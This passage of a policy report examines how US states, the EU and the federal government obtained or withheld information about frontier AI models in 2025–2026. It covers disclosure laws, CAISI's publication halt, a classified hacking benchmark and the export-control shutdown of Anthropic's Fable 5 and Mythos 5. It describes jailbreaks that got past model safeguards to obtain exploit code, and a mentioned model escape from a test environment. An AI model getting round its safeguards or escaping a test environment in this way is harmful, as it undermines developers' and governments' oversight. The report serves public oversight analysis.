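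Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor would check whether a company has complied with the disclosure rules, but would not be asked to test what a model can do. The auditor would see unredacted documents, though the company could insist that it read them on the premises and take no copies. State officials may receive only a redacted report, and any unredacted copy that reaches them would be exempt from the Illinois freedom of information law.

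Bullock thinks the audit provisions are well designed but expects them to weaken over time. Because the company chooses and pays its auditor, auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Illinois also did not explicitly give its officials the power to write minimum standards.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 under its power to regulate the single market. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so legislators could hardly have used it to justify the Act.

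Since August 2025, developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can request. They have further duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that they will. They must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

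The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on a model's abilities, tests, remaining risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. They must file an initial incident report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within 15 days for some other harms. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

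In some respects the European public gets less information than the Californian public. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to publish a summary of a model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and EU officials must protect trade secrets. The AI Office may therefore have a detailed report on a model while the public sees a short summary or nothing.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
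|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Public sees | Framework; report at release | Framework; report at release | Framework; report at release; redacted audit | Summary of training data; safety summaries where necessary |
| Officials receive | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use | Full model report and framework |
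| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on harm |
| Confidential | Incident reports; internal-use summaries | Internal-use summaries | Incident reports; internal-use summaries; unredacted audits | Trade secrets; unpublished parts of model reports |

### What survives of the argument

Governments can learn about unreleased AI models without invoking national security, so the strong form of the argument, that they can't, is false. California and the EU already require developers to disclose information, some of it to the public, without involving an intelligence agency, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that will do the same from January 2027. The state laws are also evidence against the claim that treating models as a security matter rules out public disclosure, since the states passed them even as the federal government expanded its security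 channel.

Democratic governors signed all three state laws, so defenders can reply that the argument was always about a Republican Washington. That is fair, but it narrows a general claim about AI policy to one about a particular president and Congress. The record in Washington is also mixed. In July 2026 Erin Houchin, a Republican representative from Indiana, supported a pending federal transparency bill, saying in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that a model's escape from its developer's test environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", though she also spoke of staying ahead of America's adversaries. Trahan, a Democrat who helped write the bill, said the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had moved her to act. Fear of a security threat can evidently build support for a disclosure law without putting a security agency in charge of it.

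A weaker form of the argument holds up better, because the state laws provide documents but not access to models. Developers run the tests and write the summaries, so if a company misses a dangerous ability, even an honest report will omit it. A state attorney general can sue over a false statement or a broken promise, but none of the three laws lets state testers run an unreleased model. In 2024, British testers found that an old attack prompt still defeated the new Claude's safeguards, which nobody could have learned from Anthropic's safety framework.

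The states would probably struggle to use such access anyway. Bullock writes that the federal government has "orders of magnitude" more expertise and resources for complex regulation than the states do, and that nobody else could realistically be trusted with high-stakes national security projects. This is clearly right for tests that draw on secret weapons knowledge, but less clearly right for tests of whether a model's refusals work, since private evaluators already run those.

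The EU is a partial exception. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, through the developer's interface or the model's source code, when documents are not enough. But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far this power extends to unreleased models.

The US institute first gained access in 2024, under a civilian name, and published its findings. The security framing did not create that access, though it may have preserved it after January 2025. Preserving access does not by itself require officials to keep the results secret.

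### Federal preemption

Federal law could still override these state laws. It takes precedence over conflicting state law, and Congress can bar the states from regulating a subject altogether. The California Legislature wrote into SB 53 that the law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The federal government can also weaken SB 53 without passing a preemption statute. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A confidentiality term in a federal security testing agreement might therefore excuse a developer from disclosing something to Californians, although a court would have to find a strict conflict.

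In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. According to Bullock, it would have eliminated nearly all laws specific to AI and put "essentially nothing" in their place. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. President Trump then issued an executive order that threatened states with Justice Department lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway.

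On March 20, 2026, the White House again asked Congress for preemption, as part of a wider plan for AI legislation. It argued that frontier AI development was inherently interstate and had "key foreign policy and national security implications". It also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that this would leave nobody overseeing general-purpose models for dangers such as help with bioweapons.

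This is the clearest evidence of foreclosure so far, because officials cited national security as a reason to close existing public channels. It isn't proof, since the administration opposed most AI regulation and might have made the same request on commercial grounds alone.

A draft bill in June offered a less one-sided bargain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the draft, by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which became known as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In return, federal officials would have enforced disclosure rules copied in places almost word for word from SB 53. They could also have set a minimum quality for the documents, which California cannot do.

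Supporters of the draft suggested that it would displace only the three state laws on frontier models. Bullock expects courts to read it more broadly and to consider what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots might be displaced if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

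On June 16, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to drop the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They were defending their power to legislate, not necessarily supporting disclosure, but the 98 Republicans were willing to leave room for state regulation of AI. Preemption returned in September, when Senate negotiators combined it with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

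Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. California's law remained in force, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect on January 1. If Congress preempts these laws, how much the public loses will depend on what Congress passes in their place. The June draft would have kept most of the published documents, while the March plan offered no mandatory replacement. Bullock was more concerned that preemption would block laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when more capable models may lead legislators to require more than documents.

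## April to July 2026: a classified benchmark and the end of published US test results

Federal officials were making their AI tests more secret while state legislators were writing disclosure laws. The change began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for security flaws. On June 2, President Trump ordered a classified test for models with unusual hacking ability. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results.

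### Mythos Preview and the White House

In the simulated network attack that Britain's AISI reported on in April, Mythos Preview got further when it could use more tokens, and its results were still improving at the testers' limit of 100 million. An attacker who used more tokens might therefore do better than the published scores suggest.

CAISI had its own figures but did not publish them until July, when they appeared as comparison scores in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, along with the patch for each. The model has to turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code. Mythos Preview earned 57 percent of the available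 credit, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, both of which were on general sale. On a set of hacking puzzles, though, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 percent and Mythos Preview 65.6 percent, so Mythos Preview's lead was mainly in building working attacks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had no responsibility for testing AI, but he worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive to his concerns, though she did not usually deal with AI policy. Her interest helped to reopen contact with Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. The account relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with Trump's later order, which listed the Treasury first among the responsible agencies.

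This episode is good evidence for those who defend treating unreleased models as a national security matter. An administration that took office hostile to most AI oversight began planning a new review of models within weeks of learning about a threat to banks. The episode is weaker evidence that the review had to be secret, because Anthropic and the British institute had already published much of the alarming information, and Bessent did not need a classified benchmark to be alarmed.

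### CAISI loses ground

CAISI was the obvious body to lead the response because it had a testing staff and agreements with the main developers. But it was small and had no settled leadership. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Accounts of Collin Burns's departure in April differ. A Commerce Department official told The Daily Signal that the department had chosen someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials had asked Burns to resign. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites The Hill's account that the White House pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI,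 which could count as either expertise or a conflict of interest. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research.

In May the Commerce Department took down the web page announcing CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal hid very little, because news outlets had covered the agreements the day they were announced. But NIST had also used the page to disclose the number of completed evaluations, the only official measure of how much testing CAISI had done.

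The Wall Street Journal described the June order as a win for Bessent and for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some officials complained to the newspaper that Trump was giving a new group work that CAISI already did, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The two men also quarreled. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved.

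Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on June 30, took over as acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the center still had none.

The Treasury is a civilian department, and Bessent had influence partly because banks and utilities trusted him, so this was not simply a case of intelligence agencies prevailing over civilian ones. But unlike CAISI and its predecessor, neither the Treasury nor the NSA had ever published results from testing a frontier model.

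### What section 3 of EO 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers frontier models and assigns the work to the Treasury, the NSA (for the Defense Department) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (for the Department of Homeland Security). They had 60 days, until August 1, to set up the scheme. They also had to consult several White House officials and the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. The scheme has four steps.

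1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. The director need not consult the Commerce Department.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
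3. If so, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The agencies may share the benchmark's results with developers and researchers, but Trump did not require them to report to Congress or publish a summary.

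The sentence that gives the NSA's director this power is unclear. It assigns "such a determination" to the director after a clause about both setting the threshold and sharing results. Read narrowly, that phrase covers only setting the threshold. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* assumes that the NSA also decides whether each model exceeds the threshold, which is a sensible reading because someone has to decide. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, thought the director would also decide when to share results. The order does not settle the question, and the White House has not published the voluntary framework that might.

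The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing also covers permits and advance clearance. Trump had little choice about including it because, as Just Security points out, he could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute, and he cited none.

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to a selected group of users, such as banks and power companies. The order doesn't determine when, or whether, the developer releases the model to the public. News reports often got this wrong. Gizmodo, for example, wrote that companies could give the government access up to 30 days before a model's "wider release". Just Security calls this reading mistaken, and the order's text supports Just Security. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

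Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government less time and still comply. The order doesn't specify what happens if a developer skips the trusted partners and sells the model directly to the public. It also doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' privileged access can last. Just Security warns that officials and a few companies could keep a powerful model to themselves indefinitely.

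That risk depends on the companies cooperating, and Just Security thinks they have reason to. Large developers help write the rules and gain government approval, and perhaps some protection from smaller rivals. Trump told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and named no other group. Axios had seen the government's growing interest in testing as a sharp change of policy, but Just Security sees the order as more of the same: broad discretion for the president and private bargains with industry, outside the usual rulemaking procedure. Both can be right, since the administration has changed its view of the danger while governing in the same way as before.

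The Congressional Research Service noted that large developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find serious problems. The agencies had to pay for the work from their existing budgets. They would also be collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal computer systems, making those systems attractive targets. That risk complicates the case for classified testing, because secret information is safer with the government only if the government can protect it.

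### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's summary. The Journal cited unnamed sources and linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

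The White House did not publicly confirm the instruction or give a reason for it. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so the change affected what the public learned but did not directly affect what the government knew.

It is unclear whether officials meant the halt to be temporary. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described the same report as an instruction to stop and did not mention a pause. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House finished the voluntary framework in August. If the halt was to last only until the order took effect, it should have ended then. In November, ABC News still said the center had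 stopped publishing its research, which is not quite accurate because NIST had released two CAISI assessments of Chinese models in July. No official seems to have announced that the halt was over or that those models were exempt.

The instruction also went further than the order it was supposed to serve. Trump asked for a classified benchmark of hacking ability. He did not mention tests of biological knowledge, safeguards or reliability, or tell anyone to stop publishing. NSA officials could have built their benchmark while CAISI kept releasing reports on other subjects.

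### Objections to the halt, and the case for it

On June 26, Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In the letter, Budd (2026) argued that open findings help outside researchers and testing organizations, which strengthens the American AI industry. He also praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese and American models, and for exposing security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so that businesses could avoid them.

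He conceded a good deal to the security agencies. He supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure, called the NSA's expertise critical, and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. He asked only that officials let the center publish "to the extent possible". He did not ask who had ordered the halt, under what authority or for how long. A press release from the Office of Senator Ted Budd four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), was blunter, with the demand to resume in its headline.

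Budd's letter argued for openness on national security grounds, which shows that treating AI models as a national security matter doesn't have to lead to secrecy. But his reasons have little to do with letting voters judge what officials and American companies are doing. Both of his examples of useful CAISI reports are about DeepSeek, so the White House could have satisfied him with more reports on Chinese models.

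Policy researchers were more concerned about trust in the government. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration was hard to trust as an overseer because it had gutted the relevant agencies, could not decide whether to regulate AI and was open to outside interests. Transformer contrasted CAISI's treatment with that of Britain's testing institute, which is the British government's main office for overseeing frontier AI. In its view, the American system for vetting models had little influence on what happened to them. If so, publishing test results mattered more, since a critical report might influence a company even when officials could not.

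Nobody in the administration has set out a full public case for the halt, but one can be made. ABC News compares AI testing with the government's crash tests of cars, whose results are public. But a poor crash-test score doesn't help anyone crash a car, whereas a high hacking score may help a criminal gang choose a model to use or a foreign intelligence service choose one to steal. If CAISI had published hacking scores before the NSA chose its threshold, an adversary could later have estimated the threshold by comparing the scores of models the NSA treated as covered with the scores of those it did not. Developers might also hesitate to hand over unreleased models, especially without safeguards, if they expected a public report to describe the models' weaknesses.

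The threshold argument is persuasive, but it justifies only a short pause in publishing hacking scores. The worry about developers is also plausible, though OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the halt became public. Calling for a stronger center isn't the same as asking it to publish, but it suggests that at least one large developer was not trying to avoid civilian testing.

The argument that publishing test results helps attackers is harder to reconcile with the government's own conduct. In July, NIST published CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading American model in February. In ten tasks that involved building a working attack, the model never refused. These findings could help cybercriminals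 choose a free tool.

Officials could fairly reply that any attacker could have tried GLM-5.2 without reading the report, and that companies needed the warning. But both points apply equally to American models already on sale, whose weaknesses customers can also explore. They support secrecy only for models that outsiders can't yet use, a much smaller category than the instruction reportedly covered.

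### Counting the published reports

The effect of CAISI's halt on public information depends on how much the center had been publishing. On May 5, 2026, NIST put the total number of evaluations at more than 40 but did not list them. By then, CAISI and its predecessor had published five reports devoted to particular models or developers.

Two of the five reports were joint British and American ones from 2024, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The other three covered Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* then rated Moonshot AI's model the most capable from China at the time of its release. The last report before the halt, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek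 V4 Pro*, put that model about eight months behind the frontier.

| Published | Models | Developer's country | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | United States | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | United States | Yes |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek models | China | No |
| After tests in November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | No |
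| *June 2026* | *Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing* | | |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | No |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (with Britain) | China | No |

If the official total includes all five of the earlier reports, the public saw fewer than

5 ÷ 40 = 12.5 percent

of the evaluations. The true share may be lower. NIST gave the total immediately after describing tests under its agreements with American developers, and wrote of "more than 40 such evaluations". If that excludes Chinese models, only the two reports from 2024 count, and the share falls below 5 percent. If it also excludes tests from before the center's change of name in June 2025, the share may be zero. These figures are rough in any case, because NIST did not explain what counts as one evaluation and a single report can cover several models.

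Before the halt, the US government had published almost nothing about unreleased American models. The reports on Claude and o1 appeared only after those models were released. CAISI seems never to have published a separate report on an American model under its new name, so that series had effectively ended in December 2024, eighteen months before officials told the center to stop.

CAISI continued to publish reports on Chinese models. It had published three in the roughly seven months to May 2026, and it published two within a single week in July. Someone who counted only published reports would conclude that the halt had failed. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after that model's release. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had completed in April, and it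 completed all 32 in one of ten attempts.

The July reports also contained some information about American models. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI listed scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by name, after switching off some of their safeguards to measure what they could do. Six days later, in the text of the Kimi K3 assessment, the British and American testers gave a single average score for the strongest American models, 28.5 steps out of 32. They also said that four publicly released closed models had completed the entire network attack, but did not name them. The lack of names may have been due to caution or just brevity, and no official has explained it.

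Readers can check the government's work even from these brief results. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench is 21.4 percent in one report and 24 percent in the other. The difference is small and may come from a second run of the test, but nobody outside the government could have noticed it if the reports had been classified.

The halt meets one condition for displacement unusually well, since officials reportedly told a civilian agency to stop publishing amid concern about security threats. The measurable loss is small, however, because so little had been published before. Most of the loss is in reports that CAISI might have written. The center had just widened its agreements to five major developers and was testing more models than ever, so it was better placed to publish than it had been in 2024. Officials don't usually forbid reports that nobody plans to release, which suggests that some were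 planned, though no account describes one.

Britain also reduced the public's loss of information. Its institute, AISI, had a public assessment of Mythos Preview in April, and in July it published its own results on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Americans could therefore learn something about American models from a foreign government, but only as long as British ministers allowed it.

The national security framing seems to have both encouraged and discouraged publication. Rivalry with China encouraged CAISI to report on Chinese models, usually to the advantage of American ones, and the center kept doing so after June. But it was discouraged from reporting on American models, which were generally more capable, by fear of misuse. As a result, the US government published most about Chinese models, over which American officials had the least influence.

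### NIST's new evaluation platform

NIST continued to publish guidance on how to test AI. On August 7 it asked for comments on its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a method for designing evaluations for particular uses. Such guidance helps people who run their own tests, but it does not include the results of the government's tests.

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that NIST launched in late July, comes closer to filling the gap. It belongs to a different part of the agency from CAISI. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that AITE grades models in selected areas using data that is not otherwise available. Outside organizations supply the data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests. NIST keeps the data secret because a model that had seen the questions during training could score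 well without having the ability being tested.

In its road map, NIST (2026) promised a public leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the models and data it receives as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive material that is not classified. NIST has arranged to publish the results while keeping the test questions and companies' models confidential. Critics want much the same arrangement for tests of dangerous abilities.

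NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, all of which involve analyzing images or video. None measures hacking, help with weapons or the strength of a model's safeguards. AITE started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST planned to add only a few more in the first phase. The agency eventually hopes to offer hundreds of tests, at a pace that depends on its own capacity and on outside interest.

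Developers also choose whether to submit a model, and have little reason to submit one before release. CAISI's tests are voluntary too, but they cover unreleased models. Even a much larger AITE would mostly help customers compare products, and would not replace a government report on what an attacker could do with a new model.

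## June to September 2026: model releases restricted under unpublished rules

Executive Order 14409 gave officials no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI held back its newest models at the White House's request. Officials published no standard for either decision. In August the White House finished its framework for reviewing models but did not publish that either.

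### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same model with different protections. Fable 5, for general use, had training and filters meant to stop it from helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer of these protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations for defensive work. The company thought Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Fable 5's safeguards were very important.

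At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model in the United States or abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off access for everyone.

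Lutnick did not explain the threat. The same day, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

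How alarming this was depends on the kind of jailbreak. A universal jailbreak opens up a whole range of harmful abilities and would have given anyone with an account something close to Mythos 5, while a narrow one produces a particular result and little else. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would reach only routine work. Anthropic judged that Amazon's technique fell within that margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

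Officials gave only parts of a different account. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate before turning to export controls, according to the Atlantic Council. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

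### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, an ordinary export-control tool with which the bureau privately tells one company that it needs a license to export something. The letter was secret because the bureau sends such letters privately, not because it was classified. The public could read it only because Bloomberg published it on June 16.

He cited a statute that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both call this use of the powers novel, for three main reasons.

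- The department appeared to control the model itself. Earlier rules on AI had covered a model's weights.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had taken the view that using software over the internet, without receiving the technology or its source code, was not one.
- It applied a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to every foreign person in the world.

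The department's best answer on remote use is probably that a rival could extract some of the technology without seeing the weights, through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard essay counters that, under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with much labor. Mayer Brown is more sympathetic to the department on the facts, and thinks the models' reported hacking ability gave the department some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

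On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether other models on sale had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the emerging technology statute requires. Kessler answered in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an order issued by this kind of letter did not need one. He may be correct, but his answer means that the most drastic action the US government had taken against an AI model was reviewed by fewer departments than an ordinary license application, which goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

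### How the shutdown ended

On June 26, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for a list of approved organizations. He wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. A customer with employees in Canada had sued a week earlier, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

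By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to the Atlantic Council's account of the final letter, Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organizations. But Lutnick announced the same day that exporting either model no longer required a license (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The limit on Mythos 5 thus seems to have rested on a private understanding between Anthropic and the department, not a published rule.

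The new filter is the clearest case so far of a developer changing a safeguard because officials intervened, the kind of evidence that defenders of the security channel need. But it shows little about the value of government testing, because American and British officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and a private company then found the bypass. Anthropic's comparison with other models also suggests that the filter closed only a small gap.

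Nearly everything the public knows about the dispute, including the only description of a government test, comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the order had implied were inadequate. But CAISI may have formed that opinion only after June 12, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw worth fixing. A short report from CAISI would have cleared this up, but just days before the order, officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing.

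### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next models. This time officials intervened before the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

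OpenAI announced the models on June 26 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which said the government had asked for the restriction. It also said this process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. OpenAI executives said they could not share how the White House was choosing customers (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). About 20 organizations got access at first. The law firm Steptoe noted that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it.

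The public was better informed about GPT-5.6 itself. OpenAI published its own test results with the preview. It reported that the largest model, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a browser-attack test that CAISI also used. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself. Readers could see roughly why officials were nervous, but nobody outside could tell what results would have satisfied them.

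OpenAI opened the models to everyone on July 9, after technical tests and talks with officials. When Axios reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions, a White House official objected to the wording. The official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

That was legally correct. OpenAI had received a request, and EO 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had cut off customers around the world from the best models of OpenAI's main rival. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.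 A request backed by that threat can work as well as a binding order, and it is harder to challenge because it gives a company and its customers no decision to contest in court.

### A framework finished and withheld

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace this ad hoc process. On August 3, Axios reported that the White House had met its August 1 deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

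That article was the first to report the official's remark, which many critics have since quoted, that the White House would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. EO 14409 had classified the benchmark but not the framework. Other outlets reported the remark the same day, including The Next Web in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

After the remark, the White House could not defend the secrecy by saying the framework was classified. Classifying it would have required an official to make a formal decision and answer for it, and the White House did not claim that anyone had done so. It withheld the framework because it preferred to, though neither its own order nor the classification rules required that. The habit of secrecy had spread to an unclassified document, whereas critics of the national security framing often blame classification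 for keeping the public uninformed.

Officials went through the framework with companies on August 4. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies accepted the arrangement, and cites a source who said that only a handful of them were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Axios pieced together some of the contents from people briefed on the meetings:

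- a covered model is closed, meaning that its developer does not release the weights, and it has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework defines neither phrase clearly;
- nothing in the framework restricts open models, whose weights anyone can download, once they are out;
- developers should submit a version close to the one they plan to release;
- during the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access;
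- officials from several agencies take part, and no single office runs the review.

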